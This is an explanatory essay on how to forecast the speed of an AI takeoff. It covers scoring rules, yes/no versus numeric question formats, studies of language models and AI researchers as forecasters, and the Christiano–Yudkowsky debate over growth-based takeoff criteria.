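If takeoff lasts 30 months, the confident forecaster does much better because their narrow distribution put more probability near that outcome, while the uncertain forecaster does better if it lasts 5 months. They tie on the single yes/no question in both cases.

Even the CRPS involves a choice about which differences matter. When it measures time in months, every month counts equally, so the range from 96 to 192 months gets 32 times the weight of the range from 3 to 6. Each of the seven thresholds above is double the one before, so every doubling gets equal weight. This is closer to how people argue about takeoff, where the difference between three months and six matters more than the difference between 150 and 153.

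Scorers can also ignore differences within part of the range. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), a paper on rainfall forecasting, uses a threshold-weighted CRPS because differences between radar signals too weak to indicate rain would otherwise dominate the score. It replaces every value below the rain threshold with the threshold itself, in both forecasts and observations, and then calculates the CRPS as usual. A scorer who did not care how much longer than ten years a takeoff lasted could likewise count every longer duration as ten years, and the score would still be proper.

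### Ladders of yes/no questions

A platform that offers only yes/no questions can recover much of a distribution by asking several with different thresholds. Each answer is a point on the forecaster's cumulative distribution, and subtracting neighbouring answers gives the probability of each interval. For example, the uncertain forecaster's 36% for a takeoff of less than 12 months and 50% for one of less than 24 months imply a 14% chance that it lasts between one and two years.

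If the shape of the distribution is known, two questions are enough to recover it. For a lognormal, an answer of 50% at 24 months sets the median, and an answer of 15% at 3 months then gives s = ln(24/3)/1.04, or 2.0. If the shape is unknown, asking about more thresholds helps, though each adds less information than the last.

A ladder also loses less information about the outcome, because the resolved questions together show which interval the true value fell into. Under the earlier assumptions, if the thresholds divide a bell curve into equally likely intervals, the share of information kept rises quickly as thresholds are added.

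| Number of thresholds | Number of intervals | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64% |
| 2 | 3 | 79% |
| 3 | 4 | 86% |
| 4 | 5 | 90% |

This agrees with Altman and Royston's advice that the loss "can be quite small" with four or five groups. Harrell (2018) makes the same case for clinical trials, where recording ordered categories instead of only yes or no can detect smaller effects with the same number of patients. But a question writer has to choose the thresholds before anyone knows which values are likely. If takeoff lasts three weeks, questions with thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 40 years will all have the same answer.

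The ladder doesn't show how probability is distributed within each interval. The 14% between one and two years could be spread evenly or concentrated in the thirteenth month. The open-ended intervals at the top and bottom are a bigger problem. The uncertain forecaster puts 15% of the probability above 192 months. Takeoffs in that tail add about 36 months to the forecaster's expected duration if they last 20 years on average, and about 180 months if they last 100 years. The tail may also include futures where takeoff never finishes, which need a separate question.

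At the other end, "less than three months" includes both a takeoff of ten weeks and one of ten hours. Extending the lognormal curve gives a 0.3% chance of a takeoff in less than three days, but that figure comes from the choice of curve, and the forecaster may never have considered it.

Asking for quantiles avoids some of this. The question writer sets the probabilities and the forecaster gives a duration for each. For a probability of 5%, the forecaster gives a duration such that takeoff has a 5% chance of being shorter. The thresholds therefore fall where the forecaster thinks the likely values are. The COVID-19 Forecast Hubs collected predictions of cases and deaths from many research groups in this form. According to Bosse and colleagues, a score based on the intervals between pairs of these quantiles approaches the CRPS as the number of equally spaced intervals increases.

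#### Coherent answers

The probabilities on a ladder must never fall as the threshold rises, because every takeoff shorter than 12 months is also shorter than 24. Someone who answers 40% for less than 12 months and 30% for less than 24 implies a −10% probability that takeoff lasts at least 12 months but less than 24.

On a prediction market, such prices would offer a guaranteed profit. A trader could buy Yes on "less than 24 months" for 0.30 and No on "less than 12 months" for 0.60, spending 0.90. If takeoff lasts less than 12 months, the first share pays 1. If it lasts 24 months or more, the second pays 1. If it falls in between, both pay. The trader gets back at least 1 in every case. Such trading should remove the inconsistency between the prices if people have enough money and interest to do it.

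In a survey, nobody profits from correcting the mistake, so the organisers have to do it. They can, for example, replace the two conflicting answers with their average, 35% for each. This lowers the total Brier score whatever happens. The score falls from 0.85 to 0.845 if takeoff lasts less than 12 months, from 0.65 to 0.545 if it lasts between 12 and 24 months, and from 0.25 to 0.245 if it lasts longer. Averaging makes the answers consistent, but the organisers still can't tell from them what the forecaster believed.

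Group forecasts can be incoherent even if every individual is coherent. If the same people answer all the questions, the median probability for 24 months will be at least as high as the median for 12 months. But the 24-month median may be lower if the 12-month question attracts people who expect a fast takeoff and the 24-month question attracts sceptics.

The questions on a ladder are also not independent tests. One takeoff resolves all of them, so a forecaster who does well on seven thresholds has been right about one event. For forecasts of many events, Arnold and colleagues warn against assessing calibration (whether events happen as often as forecasters predict) separately at each threshold, because this does not test the forecast distribution as a whole.

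### When a cut loses nothing that matters

If forecasters already agree on the shape and spread of the distribution, a single probability is a complete forecast. Suppose they all accept a lognormal with s = 0.5 and disagree only about the median. Then someone who answers 82% to the 24-month question must have a median of about 15 months, and all their other probabilities follow. The outcome still loses information, since a Yes would not show whether takeoff had lasted 15 months or 5.

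A yes/no cutoff also loses little information if the possible values form two well-separated groups, as Yudkowsky's "keyhole" argument implies for takeoff. The Metaculus forecast instead puts half its probability on takeoffs of intermediate length, so how much information the yes/no question loses depends partly on who is right about takeoff.

One commenter on Erik's post gave a similar example from medicine, arguing that the flu drug Tamiflu often prevents the illness if people take it at the first sniffle but does little if they take it hours later, so an average reduction in hours of illness hides how it works. Erik doubted that recording only whether people got sick was the best alternative, but agreed that a yes/no outcome sometimes makes sense.

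When the start of a takeoff is hard to date, it is better to report a range for its length than to reduce the length to a yes or no. The yes/no form is also commonly defended as a way to remove noise, since recording a length of 25 months may seem falsely precise if nobody can date the start to within several months. But it makes errors near the threshold worse. If a takeoff lasts 25 months and someone measures it as 23, the two-month error changes the answer to a question with a 24-month threshold.

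In the remaining case, a user needs to know only whether takeoff will take more or less than 24 months, perhaps because a safety programme takes that long to complete. The probability that takeoff will take longer is then all they need from the forecast. The same probability can also serve users who would act at different levels of risk, since *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that the Brier score is an average over such users.

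The evidence behind that probability should still be numerical. Senn (2003) points out that doctors care about blood pressure because it predicts strokes and kidney damage, and that the exact reading predicts these better than a division into high and low. Another commenter on Erik's post compared this to a track coach choosing runners for the Olympics. Each runner either makes the team or doesn't, but the coach still uses a stopwatch that shows seconds, not one marked "fast" and "slow".

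## Do forecasts change when the question format changes?

The calculations so far assume that forecasters hold the same beliefs whichever question they answer, so the format only determines how much of those beliefs they report. Experiments show that this isn't always true. In surveys, AI researchers give later dates for advanced AI when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. AI models that do better on yes/no questions can also do worse on numeric questions about the same events, so the format affects which forecasters look good.

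### AI models forecasting a strategy game

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared yes/no and numeric questions using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technology and go to war. Computer players play each game, so the researchers can find out what happens without waiting years. They freeze the game at turn 60, give a language model a written report on the state of the world, and ask about later turns. A yes/no question might be whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than they had at turn 60. The matching numeric question is how much money they will have at turn 180, and the model answers with five quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

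The study covered 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Merrill and colleagues ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard benchmarks, and tested whether higher-ranked models made better forecasts. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models was always the more accurate, and −1 would mean that it was always the less accurate. The correlation was +0.45 on the yes/no questions and −0.42 on the numeric questions about the furthest turn (95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02).

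The reversal appears only at long range. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the benchmark in full and gives the yes/no correlations for each turn, so readers can compare the two formats.

| Correlation between capability and accuracy | 30 turns ahead | 210 turns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (Brier score) | +0.63 | +0.56 |
| Numeric questions (CRPS) | +0.67 | −0.42 |

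The choice of best model therefore depends on which score is used. Among nine models that Lee and colleagues compared closely, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score, while o3 had the best CRPS. Gemini 2.5 Flash was worst on the yes/no questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the numeric ones. For the furthest turn, the nine models also did poorly in absolute terms, with an average Brier score of 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

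Differences between the two sets of questions could explain the reversal. Merrill and colleagues tested this by deriving yes/no probabilities from the models' numeric answers. For each quantity and turn, they set a threshold at the median outcome and calculated the probability the model had put above it. They did this for the four quantities that often fall during a game: money, territory, population and number of cities. Capability correlated with accuracy at +0.50 by the Brier scores of these derived probabilities and at −0.51 by the CRPS. Both scores used the same forecasts, so the change of sign came from the scoring alone. The test doesn't show whether a model would give the same probability if asked the yes/no question directly.

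### How a single threshold hides the error

The CRPS also counts errors at thresholds that nobody would think to ask about. Suppose two models each put 90% on a treasury of 500 gold, which turns out to be correct. The moderate model puts the other 10% on 10,000 gold, and the extreme model puts it on 1,000,000. If the question is whether the treasury will exceed 1,000 gold, both models assign 10% and get a Brier score of 0.01. Their CRPS values are 95 and 9,995, because the extreme model is off by 10 percentage points at 990,000 more thresholds.

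Merrill and colleagues traced the models' poor numeric scores to the upper end of the distribution. They scored each quantile separately with the pinball loss, which for a 90th percentile is 0.1 per unit above the outcome and 0.9 per unit below it. At 30 turns ahead, the more capable models gave better 90th percentiles (a correlation of +0.78). At 210 turns ahead, they gave worse ones (−0.57), because they had raised their estimates to follow growth that later stopped. The correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed.

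At the furthest turn, the models' 90th percentiles were higher than only 61% of outcomes on average, when well-calibrated ones would be higher than 90%. The more capable models came closer to 90%, so they were not simply overconfident. Their higher estimates covered more of the outcomes but overshot others by so much that their average score was worse.

### Exponential growth that stops

The game is complex, so Merrill and colleagues also simulated 50 epidemics. In each one, daily infections grow exponentially until a public-health intervention, always after day 60, cuts transmission by 30–70%. The models received the first 60 days as an unlabeled list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Here too, more capable models had worse CRPS values, with a correlation of −0.62.

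In a control experiment using series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, the correlation was +0.61, rising to +0.70 when the drop was permanent. The paper's appendices give the first figure as +0.52 in one place and describe the control as showing no correlation in another, but no version is negative. The reversal therefore appears when exponential growth comes before the crash, not with a crash alone, because a model that detects the exponential can extrapolate it to enormous values.

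All 50 simulated epidemics slowed down, however, so extrapolating the early growth could only make a model's forecasts less accurate. Merrill and colleagues did not test continued exponential growth, arguing that it would not help to identify the cause. But such a test would help someone decide which model to trust, since a model that overshoots when growth slows might be the most accurate when growth continues. Forecasters of AI takeoff don't know whether growth will slow or continue.

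Measles gives a fairer test because the researchers didn't choose outbreaks for how they ended. They included every usable season in US states and territories between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine, which gave 1,339 series. From 12 weeks of case counts, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse ones 16 and 20 weeks ahead (−0.42 and −0.41). The pattern also appeared for COVID-19 in 60 countries, house prices in 19 US cities and 12 episodes of hyperinflation, all of which Merrill and colleagues picked because the trend had broken. It did not appear for influenza, where even the most explosive epidemics overshot far less than severe measles outbreaks.

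The measles data also show that a series of yes/no questions can miss the problem, even when the thresholds are spaced sensibly over the plausible range. Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores for the 16-week forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. The error that the CRPS captured must have come mainly from case counts higher than almost any that occurred.

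### Objections to the reversal

Models that score higher on the capability index are also newer, and their developers trained them differently, so the result may not reflect capability alone. But the correlation is stronger when models are compared within the same company. On the four quantities that often fall, it goes from −0.51 to −0.76 after adjusting for the developer, and it is −0.80 among OpenAI's ten models alone.

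Merrill and colleagues also tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). In forecasts of simulated epidemics 210 days ahead, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Without post-training, the larger model's errors were about 20 times the smaller model's on a trimmed average. Neither size nor post-training increased errors this much on the linear series. This is good evidence that the effect isn't just a by-product of the index, although it comes from one family of models that answered by continuing a list of numbers instead of giving quantiles.

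The evidence from the game is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because the 2,310 numeric questions Lee and colleagues list come from only 11 games. The confidence intervals show how much the correlation might change with a different set of models, but they don't account for the choice of games. Much of the effect also comes from questions about the civilisations' money. Without those questions, the correlation at the furthest turn for the other quantities that often fall is −0.26, which is compatible with chance.

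A practical objection is that nobody would ask for a forecast without saying what the numbers were. Adding this context removes the problem in some domains but not in others, and Merrill and colleagues can't yet explain why. When they named the country and start date for COVID-19, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Telling the models that the measles figures came from a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period changed nothing, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tests when asked about it directly. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but still followed the trend to a median about seven million times too high.

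Developers have released stronger models since the study, and these may behave differently. In the experiments outside the game, most of the models ran with little or no reasoning. But reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. Three of the most capable models got almost the same long-range measles scores with extended reasoning on, and in the game the correlation was somewhat more negative among the 11 models that reasoned by default.

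The most serious question is whether the verdict depends on measuring errors in absolute units. Suppose that an epidemic has an 80% chance of falling to 100 cases a day and a 20% chance of reaching 10,000. The correct 90th percentile is 10,000. A cautious forecaster says 1,000, which is ten times too low, and a bold one says 50,000, which is five times too high. Their expected pinball losses are:

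| Scale | Cautious (1,000) | Bold (50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,692 | 4,792 |
| Logarithm (base 10) of the number of cases | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The cautious forecaster's error is smaller than the bold one's when measured in cases but larger when measured as a ratio. Merrill and colleagues used logarithms only in the Llama experiment, where they took the logarithm of the finished scores rather than scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale. In the measles data, three of the models had average scores above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for the three models from Mistral. The high averages probably reflect some absurdly high forecasts, which would count much less on a logarithmic scale. The correlation also shrinks to −0.20 without the Mistral models.

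A hospital that needs beds should care about absolute numbers, but people who argue about the length of takeoff mostly care about ratios. The reversal might therefore be weaker, or absent, for takeoff forecasts. Still, the study shows that a yes/no score and a numeric score can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders.

### Asking researchers for a year or a probability

Experiments on people can test whether the format changes the forecast. The largest one on advanced AI is part of a series of surveys by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One topic was "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A randomly assigned half of respondents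 gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Asking how likely an event is by a given year is a yes/no question, while asking for the year when it reaches a given probability is a date question answered with quantiles. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same distribution either way, but the researchers' answers differed by format. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each format, the 50% point was 17 years away for researchers who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

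Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Asked for a year | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

The chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years was 50% in one format and 30% in the other. Narrower forecasts showed the same pattern. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043 was 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier as the year by which automation would have a 50% chance of happening.

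The yes/no format also produced later dates in the surveys of 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) pointed out that nobody had tested the 2016 difference statistically, but the difference recurred in two later surveys, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, for a combined 50% date of 2047. The yes/no format alone would have given about 2057, and the other format about 2040.

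Nobody has established why the formats produce different forecasts. The years in the question may act as a hint. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that the plausible dates fall within that range and spread the probability over it. If so, a survey that asked about 5, 10 and 15 years would get earlier forecasts.

The effect matters for takeoff because the survey respondents estimated how likely AI is to be vastly better than humans 2 years and 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. Their median answers were 10% and 60%. A lognormal distribution through those two points has a median of about 19 years, compared with 28.1 months for the Metaculus numeric question on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. The starting points can't explain this gap, since high-level machine intelligence is much more demanding than weak AGI and should be followed by superintelligence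 sooner. The forecasters, the dates of the forecasts and the definitions of the end point all differ, so the format may explain only a small part of the gap. But if the pattern from the other questions holds, the same researchers' answers would have implied a shorter takeoff if they had been asked for a number of years.

### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the event had a larger effect than the format. Some respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", which occurs when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Like high-level machine intelligence, it is defined by what is feasible, not what employers adopt. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. In all three surveys, researchers predicted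 it would come more than 60 years later.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The occupation date for 2016 comes from the 122-year forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023, 1,714 people answered the tasks question and 774 answered the occupations question. Among respondents who answered in years, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Asking about occupations instead of tasks raised the median by 50 years, while changing the format of the tasks question raised it from 20 years to about 40.

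Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or forecast adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions. In that case, the two groups were forecasting different events and the gap isn't purely a framing effect.

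Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and pools the answers, which gives a 50% date of 2073. One reason is selective citation. Of the seven articles Adamczewski found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks, which was 69 years earlier than the date for occupations, and one gave both. Pooling prevents this selection, but the resulting date answers neither question as respondents read it. A single date also describes the forecasts for occupations badly, because the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%.

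Later readers can lose track of the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as performing most professions at least as well as a typical person. That standard is far lower than the survey's and would make the gap look unsurprising.

Newer data could show whether these effects persisted through the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

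### Bins and answer scales

Many numeric questions divide the range into bins and ask for the probability of each. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people start by assigning every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They called the result partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question partitions the possibilities.

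Suppose someone would give a takeoff of under two years a 30% chance after careful thought, but reports a figure halfway between 30% and the probability each answer would get if all were equally likely.

| Categories in the question | Equal share for under two years | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year, 1–2, 2–5, 5–10, over 10 | 40% | 35% |
| Under 2 years, 2–5, 5–10, 10–20, over 20 | 20% | 25% |
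| Under 2 years: yes or no | 50% | 40% |

A yes/no question divides the possible outcomes into two categories, which pulls answers towards 50%. A numeric question with five bins also pulls answers, but the direction depends on where the question writer puts the boundaries.

Economists have found that question format affects the answers in surveys that ask people for probability distributions. Becker and colleagues (2023) varied the bins in macroeconomic surveys after publicly registering how they expected the answers to change. In *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and found that the distributions changed in the predicted ways. Their method compares the central intervals of two distributions at every level of probability to separate differences in location from differences in width. The distinction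 matters when choosing a question format because one set of bins might make forecasters expect a longer takeoff, while another only makes them look less certain.

Bins may also have affected people's forecasts in a small trial of the Freeciv questions. Lee and colleagues asked ten people to spread probability over five bins for each of 24 numeric questions. Individuals had an average normalised CRPS of 0.171, where lower is better, and their combined forecast scored 0.154. An even spread over the bins would have scored 0.152. Partition dependence would pull people towards an even spread, but so would difficulty predicting an unfamiliar game. The trial had no yes/no questions, so it can't show whether people, like the models, change rank between formats.

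The scale used to ask for a single probability also matters. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. One version of the question listed examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Estimates from that version were nearly a million times lower than those from the ordinary version. In the *FAQ*, Grace writes that researchers have seen this effect only once and that the lower answers may not be more reliable. Grace also doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean a tiny fraction of a percent, because many others in the same survey gave 10% or more.

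Sometimes the format changes between the survey and the published result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked forecasters what percentage of its members would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the institute then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities. A forecaster who was certain that 77% of the panel would choose "moderate" and 23% "rapid" would answer 23% for "rapid", while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it.

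Asking for quantiles avoids bins, but numeric questions still have framing effects. AI Impacts asked some researchers a quantile question, in which they gave a year for each probability, and changing "task" to "occupation" moved their median by half a century. An organiser can measure such effects by randomly assigning formats and wordings, as AI Impacts does, and publishing the results for each. The size of the difference shows how far to trust any single number, even if nobody can yet tell which version is closest to the truth.

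## Have yes/no tests and bets settled the takeoff dispute?

People on both sides of the takeoff debate have looked for questions that would prove one side wrong, but they have learned little from the answers so far. Christiano's 2018 doubling criterion may not resolve for decades. His bet with Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad resolved in 2025 and shifted the odds between their views by at most a factor of two. In August 2026, five people staked $300,000 on American economic growth, but their bet concerns a somewhat different dispute.

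### The doubling criterion

Christiano gave about a 70% chance that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. He argued that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that an AI slightly worse than one that could remake the world would still have a very large effect. If a developer could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a system that transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He concluded that AI that can double output in four years should arrive well before AI that can double it in one.

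Christiano used growth as a proxy for a question he cared about more, which was whether very powerful AI would arrive in a world already in upheaval or in one that still looked like 2018.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. In the estimates, this clearly happened once, when output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It may also have happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution does not qualify, because slower doublings led up to it. This favours Christiano if recent history is the best guide. But agriculture, one of the few changes as large as the one people expect from AI, probably brought a fast doubling without a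 slower one first.

Metaculus users have been forecasting Christiano's criterion since 2018. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, they gave it 69% in early 2022, down about 4 points after Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky. In April 2025, Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) stood at 57%, with 221 forecasters. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) stood at 61%, with 45 forecasters.

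The two versions can have different answers. If growth jumped from 3% a year to 45% and stayed there, output would double within two years without an earlier eight-year doubling, which is a fast takeoff by the second version. But output would also double within four years and never within one, which is a slow takeoff by the first.

The test works only if the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise, output would also double in any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling, unless it fell in the other three years.

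### If neither doubling happens

World output may never double within four years. On a Metaculus question by WilliamKiely (2020), *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, 92 forecasters gave a 43% chance of such a doubling before 2050. That figure includes fast takeoffs as well as slow ones, since output that doubles in one year also doubles within four.

The main question is due to resolve in 2050, and a slow takeoff by then can't be more likely than a doubling of any kind by then, which forecasters put at 43%. So the 57% can't be the probability of a slow takeoff by 2050, unless the two groups of forecasters disagree. Some people may be counting doublings after 2050. Others may be assuming that output will double quickly one way or the other and forecasting only the order. If everyone made that assumption, the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 would be 0.57 × 0.43,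 or about 25%, with an 18% chance of a fast takeoff and a 57% chance of no doubling. Anyone who quotes the Metaculus figure as the probability of a slow takeoff by 2050 may be giving more than twice the forecasters' actual estimate.

### Worlds close to the boundary

Christiano defended the criterion in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, using a model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people. Total output is then AI's output plus everyone else's. Suppose that other output grows by 3% a year and AI's output grows by a factor of g. If AI produces a times as much as everyone else at the start of a year, total output doubles over that year when

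1.03 + ga = 2(1 + a), or a = 0.97 / (g − 2).

If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces 97% as much as the rest of the economy. Four years earlier, AI produced only about 1% as much. Total output more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's output grows faster, the takeoff can count as fast.

| Yearly growth in AI's output | Growth in total output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Takeoff |
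|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.1 times | Slow |
| 3 times | 2.2 times | Slow |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 times | Fast |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | Fast |
| 10 times | 1.3 times | Fast |

The boundary is growth of about 3.2 times a year. People would see much the same events whether growth was 3.1 or 3.3 times, but the question would resolve in opposite ways.

In the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but put almost all of it on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. His probability for truly abrupt scenarios, which another writer had compared to teleportation, had fallen below 10%. He had moved towards Yudkowsky on the yes/no question but away from him on how abrupt takeoff would be, which was what they were arguing about.

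Christiano expected several things to slow takeoff compared with the model. People and AI working together should produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. The supply of computers and other capital can't grow as fast as the supply of AI workers, and investment in AI can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. But takeoff could be faster because developers may put most of their AI to work on AI research. Few people do that research, so AI could speed it up once it can do the work of millions of people, long before it can do the work of billions.

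He concluded that takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on how people value AI research relative to other work. He thought the biggest unknown was how much revenue AI would earn before it transformed the economy. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, but with tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how output was counted. One commenter replied that people would add a negligible amount to AI's output, but would consider slow takeoff likely if persuaded otherwise. This disagreement was more useful than the one over the original question, because economists can try to estimate how well AI substitutes for people.

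### Growth may give no warning

Yudkowsky rejects the second step of Christiano's argument, that a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect. In their 2021 exchange, one of his comparisons was with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases k more on average. The reaction dies out if k is 0.999 but grows until something stops it if k is 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, a single neutron has become 0.00005 neutrons on average in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. The builders of the first working reactor did have an almost critical one before it, but only an hour earlier.

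Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could produce a big improvement that nothing had exploited before. AI developers, he argued, will try to make every system useful and should find such improvements early. Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2022 account of the debate, thought this answer greatly weakened the chimpanzee example. Christiano's answer doesn't refute the chain reaction example, since a developer who wants a useful system may still find that no system below some level of ability can improve itself.

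Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth until a sudden end because of regulation, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if officials take years to approve it. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as a one-year doubling, though nobody would then be left to record the result.

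Daniel Kokotajlo, who was corresponding author on the AI Impacts check, rejects the criterion for a different reason. Kokotajlo cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and this could come years before growth speeds up. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might find it worth the price. Persuading officials that the existing safeguards are good enough might also take much less time than building factories and displacing established firms, which takes years.

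Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. A commenter objected that growth was already unusually fast in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, about twice the world rate. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the precedent and agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output.

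Kokotajlo's own forecast depended on the measure. He gave a hard takeoff a 70% chance in the everyday sense and about 85% by the doubling criterion. He would prefer to define a slow takeoff by conditions such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether several projects are close to the frontier. These conditions are closer to what people worry about but, as he admits, much harder to resolve.

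Output is also hard to measure when some prices collapse. Suppose that AI makes $50 worth of the goods in a fixed $100 basket 10 times cheaper and leaves the rest unchanged. The basket now costs $55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If those goods become 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50, and the same income buys slightly less than twice as much. Measured this way, output never doubles, however cheap those goods become. Statistical agencies update their baskets, but measured growth then depends on how people spend what they save. If people kept spending half their money on the cheaper goods, a continuously updated index would show a 100-fold increase in output after the 10,000-fold price drop.

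Christiano was willing to use measures other than growth. When Yudkowsky complained that smooth trend lines don't show when AI will gain the abilities that matter, Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and invited Yudkowsky to propose something better. It is fair to ask that of anyone who claims that events have proved them right, but it doesn't address Kokotajlo's objection that the easily measured quantities may all change too late.

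### The search for a bet

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano spent two hours online looking for something to bet on, without success. According to Alexander, they failed because Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died, and these worlds "look the same until you are dead".

Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a bet on Codex, an early AI model for writing code. Christiano guessed that it would quickly reach a starting revenue below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

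Two people with the same best guess can still bet against each other if one is more confident, because that person gives a higher chance to results near the guess. Yudkowsky suggested a bet of this kind, in which Christiano would describe how Codex would develop and Yudkowsky would bet on every other outcome. Christiano wanted to bet only on whether revenue would be above or below some figure. Big jumps in value would surprise him, but he doubted that a commercial failure would surprise him more than it would Yudkowsky.

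Yudkowsky then proposed a bet that Christiano would win if income from Codex followed a smooth exponential and lose if it was jumpier. Neither could say how to measure jumpiness. Even if the technology improved in leaps, income might rise smoothly because programmers adopt new tools slowly. Competition could also keep income far below the value of the product.

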